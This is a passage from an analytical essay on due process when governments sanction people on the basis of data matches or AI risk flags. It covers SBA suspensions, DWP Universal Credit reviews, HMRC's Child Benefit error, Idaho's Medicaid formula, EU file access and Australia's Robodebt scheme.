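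The SBA would also struggle to deal with many replies. Its inspector general reviewed 223 cases that staff had referred to the officials who decide on suspension and debarment between December 2012 and September 2018, fewer than 40 a year (SBA OIG, 2019). If only 1% of the 870,000 borrowers replied and each reply took two hours to read and decide, the SBA would need about 70 people working full time for the whole 45 days. If 10% replied, it would need almost 700. Without those people, the agency would have to miss its deadline or confirm suspensions without reading the replies properly.

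One finding in the inspector general's report also supports the campaign. A company with a Clean Water Act conviction received an SBA-backed loan of $2.9 million while on the federal exclusion list, because lenders did not always check the list. Before 2019, then, the agency's controls were too weak to keep out even some companies that the government had already excluded.

### Contractors who missed a deadline

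The SBA also suspended contractors in January 2026, for a different reason. Its 8(a) programme gives small firms with socially and economically disadvantaged owners access to federal contracts with little or no competition. On 5 December 2025 the agency ordered all of the roughly 4,300 participants to submit three years of bank statements, ledgers, payroll records, contracts and employment files. It wanted to find shell companies and firms that passed their contract work to businesses outside the programme.

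The final deadline for responses was 19 January. Two days later the SBA sent suspension notices to more than 1,000 firms, almost a quarter of the programme, according to Ward & Berry's *SBA Issues Suspension Notices to 8(a) Participants That Failed to Timely Respond* (2026). Ward & Berry, a law firm, guessed that artificial intelligence had "likely" done the first screening by flagging incomplete responses, and wondered whether it had made mistakes. A fixed rule that checked for each required file would have been just as fast, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could have listed the firms that sent nothing.

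Either way, the finding was only that documents were missing. The law firm Bradley (2026) noted that many suspensions appeared to follow automatically from a failure to submit, without any finding of fraud. A firm might have stayed silent because it was a shell, or because its one bookkeeper was closing the year's accounts over Christmas. Ward & Berry suggested that others no longer found the programme worth the trouble. Demanding documents was a reasonable way to choose firms for investigation, but it was impossible to tell from silence alone which of these explanations applied.

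The sanction is narrower than a suspension from all government work. A suspended firm cannot win new 8(a) contracts, but it must keep performing its existing ones, and agencies may still extend them. This gives a firm with long contracts some time, but a firm about to sign its first contract loses that contract and possibly the staff it had hired for the work.

Firms had 45 days to appeal to the Office of Hearings and Appeals, and the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. Decisions can be delayed for months, according to JD Supra's *SBA Issues Suspension Notices to 8(a) Firms Following Data Call*. Some SBA staff indicated that they would work informally with firms that had made an honest mistake, which was probably the best route for a small firm. But a firm that spent the 45 days in informal talks without appealing could lose its right to appeal. Bradley's lawyers also expected the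 SBA to argue that a temporary suspension for missing documents might not be appealable.

### What lawyers can do with an empty file

ATI Government Solutions, an 8(a) contractor owned by a Native American tribe, the Susanville Indian Rancheria, had lawyers who rebutted the SBA's case. The case involved no AI or automated finding. The evidence was a hidden-camera video of a woman whom the SBA identified as ATI's contracts manager. Based on her statements, the agency accused the tribe of handing control of ATI to three executives who were not disadvantaged, and ATI of passing work to companies outside the programme.

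On 21 October 2025 the SBA suspended ATI and the three executives from federal contracting and gave them 30 days to object. Two days later it suspended ATI from the 8(a) programme. ATI appealed against the second suspension in December. It argued that the woman was a former short-term employee who knew nothing first-hand about the firm's compliance and had since taken her statements back. It also argued that the film's producer had a history of deceptive editing, and that the SBA had not asked ATI any questions before acting.

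The judge ordered the SBA to file every document its officials had relied on, with numbered pages and a certificate that the record was complete. According to *In the Matter of ATI Government Solutions* (SBA Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026), the agency filed only one document, its letter of 21 October about the other suspension. It did not even file the notice ATI was appealing.

The SBA also stopped defending the statements in the video and argued instead that the contracting suspension was itself adequate evidence for the 8(a) suspension. But that suspension rested on the same video, so the agency was using one untested decision as evidence for another. Automated findings could lead to the same problem. If one agency suspends a company because of an automated flag and lists it publicly, a second agency can treat the listing as evidence without mentioning the flag.

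ATI took the dispute to court in October 2025. Its lawyers sent the judge a list of eight categories of missing documents and cited *Friedler v. GSA*, in which a court overturned a man's debarment because the agency had added two new grounds at the final stage, when he could no longer answer them. On 18 May 2026, almost seven months after the suspension, the judge sent the case back to the SBA because the record was deficient. ATI won on procedure, but the ruling did not settle whether the accusations were true.

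ATI is a small business under the SBA's rules, but it is much larger than most of the suspended borrowers. Its appeal did not depend on a statistician or special access to software. Its lawyers knew that the agency must file a complete record and defend the reasons it originally gave. A borrower who received a vague notice might have an equally good argument and never find out, because no one can see the gaps in the record until somebody requests it.

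### Small contractors and large ones

Large companies accused of cheating the pandemic programmes often settle with the government instead. Goodwin describes three settlements that the Justice Department announced in one month of 2026. SoftBank Robotics America paid over $3.5 million to resolve an allegation that it was too big to qualify for its PPP loan once its affiliates were counted. LS Cable & System USA paid $4 million, and Rockland Congruity paid $2.6 million. In fiscal 2025 the department reported more than 200 pandemic-related settlements and judgments worth over $230 million. The average was about $1.1 million, roughly 25 times the sum linked to the average suspended borrower.

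These companies faced a harsh law, which allows the government to claim three times its losses plus penalties. But a company in such a case can examine the allegation and bargain before it pays, whereas a suspended borrower is sanctioned from the start. Lawyers at Goodwin advise companies to review their old applications, prepare their defences and consider repaying voluntarily before any investigation begins. The comparison is imperfect, because a dispute about affiliates differs from the use of a fake company, and the Justice Department may also settle with small borrowers.

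The suspension rules help companies that can change. The official has to decide whether the target is responsible now, so a company may keep its contracts by showing that it has reformed. It can dismiss the managers involved, hire outside lawyers to investigate, pay for independent audits and train its staff. The official can then replace the exclusion with an administrative agreement, in which the company negotiates and promises to take such steps under supervision. A sole trader accused of lying on a loan form cannot show reform by dismissing the person accused. If she is innocent, she has nothing to reform, and her only defence is to prove the accusation wrong.

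In an article asking whether some contractors are "too big to debar", Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner (2011) argued that the government should debar more of the companies that bribe foreign officials, instead of relying mainly on fines. One obstacle is that the government may depend on a supplier. If only two companies can build a certain kind of ship, debarring one hurts the navy and leaves the other free to raise its prices.

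Large companies do get suspended, but they have strong means of getting the suspension lifted. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM in March 2008 and lifted the suspension about a week later under an agreement. It suspended BP in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP sued the agency, then got back into federal contracting in March 2014 by accepting five years of supervision. The exclusion lasted sixteen months, longer than the usual limit for a suspension, but BP was large enough to survive it.

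These are only examples, and no good statistics exist on how often officials exclude small and large companies for comparable conduct. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee reports the number of suspensions and debarments to Congress by agency but not by size of firm. Even a count by size would not show whether officials treat small firms more harshly, because small firms far outnumber large ones and would make up most of the list even if officials treated everyone alike. A fair comparison would take small and large companies that had committed similar violations and count how many in each group were suspended, were debarred, reached an agreement or faced no action.

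### Two numbers that would settle the timing

The case for suspending before a hearing depends on how many suspensions are wrong and how much the government would lose by waiting. The SBA has published neither number, though it could estimate both.

The share of suspensions reversed can understate or overstate the error rate. Suppose that 1% of the 870,000 borrowers contest their suspension and half of them win. The SBA could say that it had reversed only 0.5% of its suspensions, and a critic could say that it had lost half of the contested cases. Neither figure measures how many of the borrowers who never replied were suspended by mistake. The Supreme Court faced the same problem with the reversal rates in *Mathews*.

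A random sample would show how often suspensions were mistaken. If investigators examined 1,000 randomly chosen suspensions and found 100 mistakes, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take roughly two percentage points, so about 70,000 to 104,000 of the 870,000 borrowers would be innocent. At ten hours per case, the work would take five or six investigators a year. Before the September announcement, the SBA could have done this with the suspensions it had already imposed.

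The cost of waiting depends on what the target could do in 30 days. PPP closed to applicants in May 2021 and the disaster loan programme at the start of 2022, so a suspension in 2026 can't prevent further theft from either, only stop the borrower from getting something new. Suppose that the SBA suspects 10,000 past borrowers, that 8,000 of them committed fraud, and that 1% of both the guilty and the innocent would otherwise get a new $50,000 loan within the 30 days. If the 80 fraudsters who got loans repaid nothing, the delay would cost the government $4 million.

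Even this loss is avoidable. The SBA could write to all 10,000 borrowers, give them 30 days to reply, and hold any new applications from them in the meantime so that no money goes out. Of the 2,000 innocent borrowers, 20 would have an application held for a month, and the other 1,980 would only receive a letter. The agency could then suspend those who gave no good answer. Many letters sent to addresses from 2020 would not arrive, so the agency should also tell applicants about the hold when they apply and let them answer then. For past borrowers, suspension before notice therefore seems to gain the government almost nothing.

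The answer changes for a contractor that is still delivering. The case for an immediate stop is clearest when a supplier is suspected of forging safety certificates. Ordinary billing fraud falls between that case and an old loan. If an agency pays a contractor 1 million dollars a month and suspects it of overcharging by a tenth, the agency risks about 100,000 dollars by waiting a month and may be able to recover much of that from later invoices, while a small contractor with no other customer could go bankrupt in that month.

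Loeffler said that the Minnesota ban would apply "going forward", with no end date. Under the ordinary procedure, however, the suspensions lapse after 12 months, at the start of January 2027, unless a prosecutor requests an extension of up to six months or the SBA begins debarment proceedings. In those proceedings, the SBA would have to show that each borrower probably committed the misconduct. The number of the 6,900 borrowers it tries to debar may therefore show how many of these accusations it is prepared to prove.

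## Can the accused see the evidence? Benefit fraud

A borrower whom the SBA suspends should at least receive a notice giving the reasons. A benefit claimant in the United Kingdom may have to prove her whole claim again before anyone has accused her, and she can lose her payments if she does not do so in time. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these checks on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It keeps most of its selection methods secret because it believes fraudsters would exploit them.

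### How the DWP picks out claims

Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together an account of these methods from 51 freedom of information requests made since 2018. They found two main approaches. One matches data against other bodies' records of property, student loans, vehicle licences and earnings, which needs no AI. The other uses machine-learning models to score risk, so its flags are AI findings. Staff check the claims that either method flags.

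The two researchers identified at least five models, four of them pilots. In October 2025 the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) still reported one model in use and four in development or testing.

The model in use screens requests for an advance, a loan that covers the weeks before the first Universal Credit payment. Staff review the highest-scoring requests and approve them, refuse them or ask for more information. They also receive some randomly chosen requests with lower scores, without knowing which ones those are.

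The model has caught little fraud. The DWP told MPs in a letter that the direct saving was under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused after the model had flagged them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that the refusals amount to less than 0.2% of the advances paid in a year. The department told Trendall that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk, presumably compared with random selection. It also says that its other controls have prevented much more fraud.

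The DWP's own fairness assessment found that the model referred foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then refused the same share of referrals in both groups. The result for age is harder to defend, because the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over and those referrals were less likely to be correct. Honest older claimants therefore had to answer more mistaken flags. The DWP has promised to retrain the model.

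Far more people go through a Targeted Case Review, a check of a claim already in payment. DWP's internal paper *Targeted Case Review* (2022) describes how the department chose the first targeted cases with "risk rules" and planned to compare the results with those from randomly chosen claims. The rules were fixed and did not involve AI. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), staff completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something wrong in 243,600 (21%). Some of those claimants were getting too little money. In the other 906,000 or so cases, the claimant had to produce evidence and the reviewer found no error.

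The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third. Stevens, in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an article for the Child Poverty Action Group, cites the National Audit Office's observation that random sampling found errors at a rate similar to the first-year figure. At that stage the risk rules seem to have been little better than random selection at finding incorrect claims, though they may have found more expensive ones.

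The reviews do save money. The DWP puts the savings at £1,168 million for the first three years, against planned spending of £443 million. More than half of that is overpayments the department expects to have prevented in later years, so it depends on assumptions about how long the errors would have lasted. Even so, finding an error in one claim out of five is a good reason to continue the programme, though a much weaker reason to treat everyone it selects as a suspect.

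### What the claimant learns, and when payment stops

A review usually begins with a request for evidence, such as bank statements, proof of rent or identity documents. Regulations give the claimant 14 days to supply information, or longer if the DWP allows it. If she misses the deadline, the DWP can suspend her payments, and after a month of suspension it can end the award. It can also suspend payments earlier if it doubts her entitlement. The request lists what she must send, but the DWP does not have to tell her whether a data match, a fixed rule or a learned model selected her claim.

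She cannot appeal against the suspension itself. Stevens explains that the only legal remedy at this stage is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the DWP acted lawfully. Once the DWP decides that she was not entitled to the money, she can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal's rules then require the DWP to send her the relevant documents it holds. But she may have been without money for months by then, and the DWP can argue that the reason it picked her claim is irrelevant to whether she was entitled.

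Judicial review is hard to pursue for someone who has just lost her income. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Q for Judicial Review* (2026) lists a case in which the claimant, Q, had no lawyer and faced government lawyers. Q objected that the DWP had demanded unredacted bank transactions and broken its own procedures during a routine review, then suspended the claim and threatened to close it. The court gave permission for the case to proceed in April 2026 and set the hearing for August.

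In an earlier programme, the DWP set up a Risk Review Team during the pandemic to check claims in payment, using data matching, not the advances model. Stevens reports in *Risky business* that claimants went without payments for months after being flagged as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament in January 2022 about 29 constituents in this position, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria. Later that year the DWP told Osamor that it had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221.

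Only 4% of the suspended claims had restarted. Much of the matching was probably accurate, because gangs made many false claims in the pandemic and invented claimants do not write in to complain. But the other 96% also includes any honest claimant who could not produce the right papers, or who gave up and moved in with relatives. The low restart rate therefore does not prove that the matching was accurate, although the DWP could read it that way.

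In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) report the first empirical study of the newer Targeted Case Reviews, for which they interviewed 22 Universal Credit claimants who had been through one. They conclude that the claimants' experiences raise significant questions about how the DWP can keep the process fair as it expands to millions of people, especially since similar programmes abroad have failed badly. The interviews can show how the process goes wrong, but 22 are too few to show how often.

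The York researchers have also worked with an advice charity, the Welfare Benefits Unit, whose *Targeted Case Review* page offers advisers and their clients a guide and a video about the reviews, and a September 2026 report on how to make them fairer. Better information would probably help people who are confused by the request. In the Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman says the DWP repeatedly reviewed her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Better information would do less for someone in her position, because the review itself does the harm, even if every reviewer finds the claim correct.

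### The October answer and the November test

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied by characteristics such as age or ethnicity. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it therefore gave no figures. In November the DWP told MPs about a "limited live test" of a model that chooses Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's assurance that staff would make all the decisions.

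The two statements are compatible because the DWP distinguishes a review from a fraud investigation. Reviewers check whether a claim is correct, and an error may be an honest mistake by the claimant or the department. The claim goes to an investigator only if the reviewer suspects fraud. So if a model selects a claim and a person reviews it and then refers it, the DWP can truthfully say that no model referred it directly. The department has described the advances model in similar terms, telling one person who asked for information that the model flags potential "incorrectness" and does not flag claims for fraud investigation.

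This distinction has some substance. A reviewer who asks for a bank statement does not have an investigator's powers, and most reviews end without any finding against the claimant. But a claimant can lose her payments during a review, long before an investigator sees the file. What matters to her is whether a model selected the claim, and Spencer's wording let the department avoid that question. An MP would get a more useful answer by asking how many claims a model had selected for any kind of check, and what happened to each. That answer would include the 7,000 refused advances and show whether the new test selects incorrect claims at a higher rate than the 20% that the reviews found in 2024–25.

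### What it took to get the documents

The legal group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating the DWP's fraud algorithm in 2021 because they believed it unfairly singled out disabled people. They planned to sue, but first had to find out how the system worked, which took three years. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score. Caseworkers receive a random mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. A person appears to decide every case.

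Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, this algorithm was not causing the DWP to target disabled people unfairly. It dropped the case and offered donors their money back. The finding is good evidence about how the DWP treats a case after selection, but the score could still affect who goes into the mixture, and Foxglove suspects other DWP systems of bias. The episode also weakens the department's case for secrecy. The facts took three years to extract but favoured the DWP, which could have avoided the dispute by publishing them at the start.

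Most people who ask get much less. Of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied, the DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. It would not release the accuracy and error rates of its tools. In four cases the DWP released documents only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator. Others who had asked for the same documents and accepted a refusal received nothing. The right therefore favours people who make such requests often and know the complaints procedure, in this case campaigners and journalists.

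One request took almost four years to resolve. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked for the DWP's data protection impact assessments on its use of profiling and AI against fraud. Organisations must write these assessments before processing personal data in ways that could seriously affect people. The DWP refused in May 2022, then released heavily redacted versions in February 2023, after the Information Commissioner became involved. The Commissioner found the remaining redactions lawful. Hurfurt appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which heard the case in May 2024 and dismissed the appeal in March 2026, a delay largely due to illness.

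The First-tier Tribunal's ruling in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) shows how hard it is to argue about a document that only the other side has read. Hurfurt represented himself against two barristers. He accepted that the DWP should withhold details of its cyber security, but could not say which other passages it ought to release. The tribunal heard some of the evidence in private and gave Hurfurt a summary. He lost the appeal, but during the private session the DWP reconsidered and agreed to release more about the risks to claimants' data.

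The tribunal found that the DWP had written its assessments poorly and mixed up risks to claimants with risks to its own systems. It also thought the public notice about data use inadequate, and it declined to give significant weight to the DWP's opinion about the dangers of disclosure. It nevertheless decided that criminals would probably use the withheld material, and that preventing this mattered more than openness. It added that most of the redacted passages had nothing to do with AI, bias or automated decisions, so releasing them would tell the public little about those subjects.

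Two features of the law limit what this decision means for a claimant who wants to see the evidence against her, which was not the question before the tribunal. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a document released to one person is released to the whole world, and the tribunal could not attach conditions, such as letting Hurfurt read the assessments in confidence. It also had to judge the public interest as it stood in May 2022, so it could not take later events into account.

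Cost can be an obstacle too. Another dispute from 2026 concerned the algorithm that set the order in which the DWP moved people from older benefits to Universal Credit. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*, the tribunal allowed the appeal on the point that the department held further records, but found that locating them would cost more than the legal limit. The DWP's entry for the advances model in the government's public register of algorithms withholds information in 17 fields, Trendall found, and nobody can complain to the Commissioner about redactions there as they could about a refused request.

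### Two errors and how they came to light

A benefit claimant called "Maya" won back £19,281.06 after a three-year fight. Her lawyers infer that an algorithm played a part in the decision against her, but they have not proved it. Her case shows that a claimant can recover the money without learning why the DWP doubted her. The sum is about £535 for each month of the dispute, which few people on a low income could do without for three years. Since nobody outside the department knows what started the case, outsiders cannot look for other claimants with the same problem.

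The Child Benefit error involved another department and a simple data match, with no AI. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit and stops it when a family leaves the country for good. In 2023 it agreed to compare a random sample of recipients with Home Office records of passengers entering and leaving the UK. According to written evidence that the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, sent to MPs in December 2025, HMRC found that the match was wrong in 46% of the trial cases, then extended the scheme and removed a check against payroll records that could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. It stopped payments to about 23,500 families.

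The travel data could not show that a family had emigrated. Passenger lists include people who booked a flight and never boarded. One mother lost her benefit over a flight she had missed because her child had an epileptic seizure. Families in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin had no recorded return because they crossed an open land border. The Home Office told reporters that its records showed "an intention to travel" and were not proof of travel.

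Reporters exposed the error in October 2025, after parents told them about journeys that HMRC had misread. Each parent could refute the finding because they knew which trip it concerned. Once several had told similar stories, journalists could see that the fault lay in the match. HMRC then paused the scheme and reviewed the cases. By December 2025, according to figures journalists gave to the Open Rights Group, the review had found that at least 63% of the families, around 15,000, were still entitled to the money and that 4% had claimed incorrectly. HMRC had yet to resolve the remaining third. It had been wrong in about 94% of the cases it had resolved.

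Maya's lawyers had to guess at the cause, while the Child Benefit parents could identify it, and that probably mattered more than any difference in legal skill. HMRC could have prevented nearly all of this harm by sending each family its travel record and waiting for a reply before stopping the payment. The families would have explained the missed flights and the Dublin route, at little cost to anyone.

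Errors sometimes come to light inside the DWP as well. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the department cancelled almost 200 civil penalties from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". The number is small, but these people had paid after officials accused them of wrongdoing without the evidence to support it.

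### What a court can force open

A lawsuit can force the release of documents that a public records request cannot. In 2012, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong* after it cut their Medicaid budgets for care. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how officials had calculated the new budgets. The state replied that the formula was a trade secret, but the federal court ordered it to hand the formula over.

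The formula was in a spreadsheet. Officials had fitted it statistically to past records of people's needs and spending, so it was a learned model in the strict sense, though a very simple one. It set care budgets and was not used to detect fraud. Experts who examined it found that the state had discarded most of the records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula from the rest. In March 2016 the court ruled that the state's use of this unreliable tool violated due process. The case covered about 4,000 people, most of whom could not have paid for a statistician.

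*K.W.* is strong evidence that outside inspection can find errors that hearings miss, but it also shows that such a challenge needs favourable conditions. The claimants had a civil liberties organisation behind them and their budgets had fallen at the same time, yet the lawsuit took four years to reach that ruling. The state's reason for secrecy was also weaker than the DWP's. Knowing how Idaho turned an assessment of disability into a budget would not have helped anyone cheat much, whereas the DWP can at least argue that knowing its rules would help people avoid them. In Britain, the government has a duty of candour in judicial review, which obliges it to give the court a full and honest account of its decision. This is probably more useful to a claimant than a freedom of information request, but, as Foxglove found, it may take years to gather enough information to start a case.

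### What an accused company may read

A company that the European Commission accuses of breaking competition law, for example by fixing prices, can see the evidence without suing. The Commission first sends it a statement of objections, which sets out the facts and the legal case against it. Under Article 27 of Regulation 1/2003, the company may then read the Commission's file before it replies. The file covers everything the competition department has obtained or produced in the investigation, including documents that help the defence. The company may not see other firms' business secrets, other confidential information or the Commission's internal documents. It can take a dispute over access to a hearing officer, who is independent of the investigators.

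Under the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file, a company may see the results of a study the Commission orders for its case, together with the terms of reference and the method. A similar rule would be very useful to benefit claimants. Where the evidence consists of competitors' confidential data, the Commission can let the company's outside lawyers and economists study it in a closed data room and report without revealing the figures. This arrangement resembles the licensed representative that Stewart proposes for fraud cases, and it has worked in disputes with billions of euros at stake.

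| | Claimant under review | Claimant on appeal | Company facing the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence arrives | Only if she asks for her personal data | After the DWP has decided and reconsidered | Before the Commission decides |
| What she or it may read | Her own data, unless release would prejudice the fight against crime | Documents relevant to the decision | The file, apart from secrets and internal papers |
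| The sanction meanwhile | Payment may have stopped | Payment may have stopped | No fine yet |

EU courts enforce these rights. In 2011 the Court of Justice annulled decisions against the chemicals company Solvay because the Commission had lost part of the file and the court could not rule out that the missing papers would have helped the defence. Solvay did not have to prove what they contained. In 2022 the General Court annulled a fine of almost €1 billion on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had kept inadequate records of its meetings with other companies. A claimant whose case rests on a risk score that the DWP has not kept would have no comparable protection.

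There are good reasons for some of the difference. Competition cases are few, so the Commission can prepare a file of thousands of documents for each, while the DWP completed over 900,000 reviews in a single year. But a benefit file is usually tiny. For a data match, the equivalent of the Commission's file may be one line that names the source, the date and the entry, such as a savings account in the claimant's name. The DWP's computers could print that line in the letter for every claim that a match selects, and this would cost less than answering telephone calls from people who don't know what they have done wrong.

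### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The claim that disclosure helps fraudsters is plausible, since gangs would want to know which claims the DWP does not check. In 2019 the DWP found people sharing advice on social media about how to obtain advances by fraud. Its witnesses in the Hurfurt case said that organised gangs adapt like businesses, and that they suspected outsiders had tried to obtain information about the department's systems. The tribunal compared the problem to a thief who picks a street without cameras.

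There is little public evidence that gangs have used such information. The DWP showed the tribunal two press reports of large frauds. In one, seven people made claims with stolen identities. In the other, five people obtained £53.9 million with forged documents, and applied again whenever the DWP refused them. The tribunal noted that nothing in either report suggested the fraudsters knew how the department processed data. It asked a DWP witness for examples of criminals exploiting information obtained from the department, but she did not know whether the information criminals exchanged included anything about DWP systems that was not already public. Another team held those details. The private evidence may have been stronger, though nothing in the published summary of it suggests so.

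Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* records that the DWP once withheld its fairness analysis of the advances model, saying that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". It released a partly redacted analysis in 2024 to someone who asked for it, and published a fairness assessment in July 2025. The first refusal therefore covered too much, because either the danger was smaller than the DWP had said or the results could be published without the sensitive details.

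A regulator can sometimes see evidence that the public may not. The IMA (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the DWP and was satisfied by the information it saw there that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. This is useful reassurance, but it does not contradict the finding that the model refers more foreign nationals, because other features of a claim can be associated with nationality. This kind of inspection could check the model's accuracy without publishing anything, but it would not tell a claimant about errors in her own file, such as a savings account that belongs to somebody else.

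The DWP could settle much of the disagreement with information it already has. An independent reviewer with access to the private evidence could go through the files of prosecuted benefit frauds and count the cases in which offenders used knowledge of the department's selection methods. The reviewer should also record where the offenders got that knowledge, since a leak by an employee is no argument against telling claimants what is in their files. The department could also check whether the frauds described in its guide for fraud investigators, which was on the government website until 2024, became less common or harder to detect after the guide was taken down.

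A planned release would give a clearer answer. The DWP could publish how it selects claims for one kind of error, such as undeclared savings, keep the method for another kind secret, and check random samples of claims for both kinds before and after publication. If fraud of each kind affected about 2% of claims, roughly 7,000 checks in each of the four samples would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point in the published area. The 28,000 checks would equal about 3% of the reviews that staff completed in 2024–25. The department would have to watch for gangs moving from one kind of fraud to the other, and it should start with a method it could replace if necessary. If fraud rose only where it had published, the DWP would have better grounds for secrecy than the analogy of the thief and the cameras.

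## Do individual appeals expose a faulty system? Three benefit scandals

Suppose a hypothetical agency stops payments to 65,000 people, 49,000 of whom did nothing wrong. If 5% of those innocent people appeal and all of them win, the agency reverses 2,450 sanctions, which is under 4% of the total. A minister could then truthfully tell parliament that over 96% of the sanctions had stood, although about three-quarters of all the sanctions were wrong.

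The reasons for those reversals are more useful than the percentage. If several hundred people win by proving the same mistake, anyone who reads their cases together can find the fault in the system, but someone has to do that reading and be willing to act on it.

The example also optimistically assumes that innocent people always win and that the agency takes notice. In Australia, claimants won hundreds of appeals and the government carried on as before. In Michigan, most of the wrong findings stood until the agency reviewed them itself. In the Netherlands, parents lost their appeals because judges accepted the rule that was ruining them financially.

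### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, pays students and unemployed people a fortnightly sum that falls as their earnings in that fortnight rise. Since 2001 it has compared the earnings people report with the annual pay that employers report to the tax office. When the two differed, staff used to ask the person for an explanation and, if necessary, get fortnightly figures from the employer or bank.

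The scheme later known as Robodebt removed this last step. If someone didn't reply or couldn't produce the documents, the computer spread their annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the recorded job and treated the result as their real income. The scheme matched data and then applied a fixed rule, without using AI.

An invented example with a simplified benefit rule shows the effect. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then goes back to college and earns nothing. Her employer keeps her on its books as a casual worker all year. She claims a student benefit for the second half. The benefit drops by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income over $400.

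| | Second half of the year, as it was | Second half, as averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | $300 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,900 |
| With the 10% penalty | $0 | $4,290 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The method gives the right answer if a person earns the same amount every fortnight, which is unusual among people who move in and out of work. Around 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, according to The Conversation.

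The law had not changed, but in practice the burden of proof had moved to the recipient. Centrelink enforced the debt unless the person disproved it, often with payslips several years old. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020), by two lawyers at the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, describes this reversal. In the first version of the scheme, Centrelink added the 10% penalty to about 72% of debts. Removing the manual check increased the number of potential debts it could raise from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

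The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits. In late 2014, before the scheme began, the social services department's own lawyers had warned that income averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet avoided the problem by leaving out the word "averaging" and falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change.

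### Rulings that bound nobody

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard first appeals on benefits in private and did not publish those decisions. In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Before deciding, he had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024).

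Carney made four more such rulings that year. In September the tribunal told him it would not renew his appointment. The Canberra Times reported that the later public inquiry did not find enough evidence to infer that the decision was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Anyone who had read all 545 would have seen that the government was losing four times out of five on the same point. But the 431 decisions amounted to only about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, a rate nearly forty times lower than the reversal rate in the invented example, so an official who looked only at the share of debts that tribunals had rejected would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

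The department's lawyers reviewed adverse rulings and found no error of law in them, so they had no ground for an appeal. Kyrou recounts that a May 2018 recommendation against appealing also warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging because some tribunal members still accepted it, and did not mention the adverse rulings to the tribunal in later cases. The official who ran internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

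In Galanter's account, repeat players choose which cases to fight. This department lost hundreds of cases but let none of them set a precedent. People who won had their own debts cancelled or recalculated, but the next person had to start again.

### The test case

Victoria Legal Aid looked for a client who could take the question to the Federal Court, whose judgments are public and carry authority over the whole scheme. In February 2019 it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, from whom Centrelink was demanding $3,725.04 plus the penalty. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated without averaging and found no debt, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. New York had similarly restored Juan DeJesus's welfare payments after he sued.

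The court never had to rule on that argument, because the lawyers filed a second case in June for Deanna Amato. She had worked full time until she began studying in February, then stayed on as a casual. She received a student benefit for six fortnights between April and June. Averaging put her income for those fortnights at almost four times the true amount and produced a debt of $3,215.38. Centrelink had written to an address she had left nearly three years earlier, so she learned of the debt when the agency took her tax refund of more than $1,700.

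Centrelink had the power to obtain her payslips from her employers all along, but it did so only after she sued. It then found that it had overpaid her by $1.48, which it waived. Later documents showed that, by its own calculations, it had in fact underpaid her by about $480.

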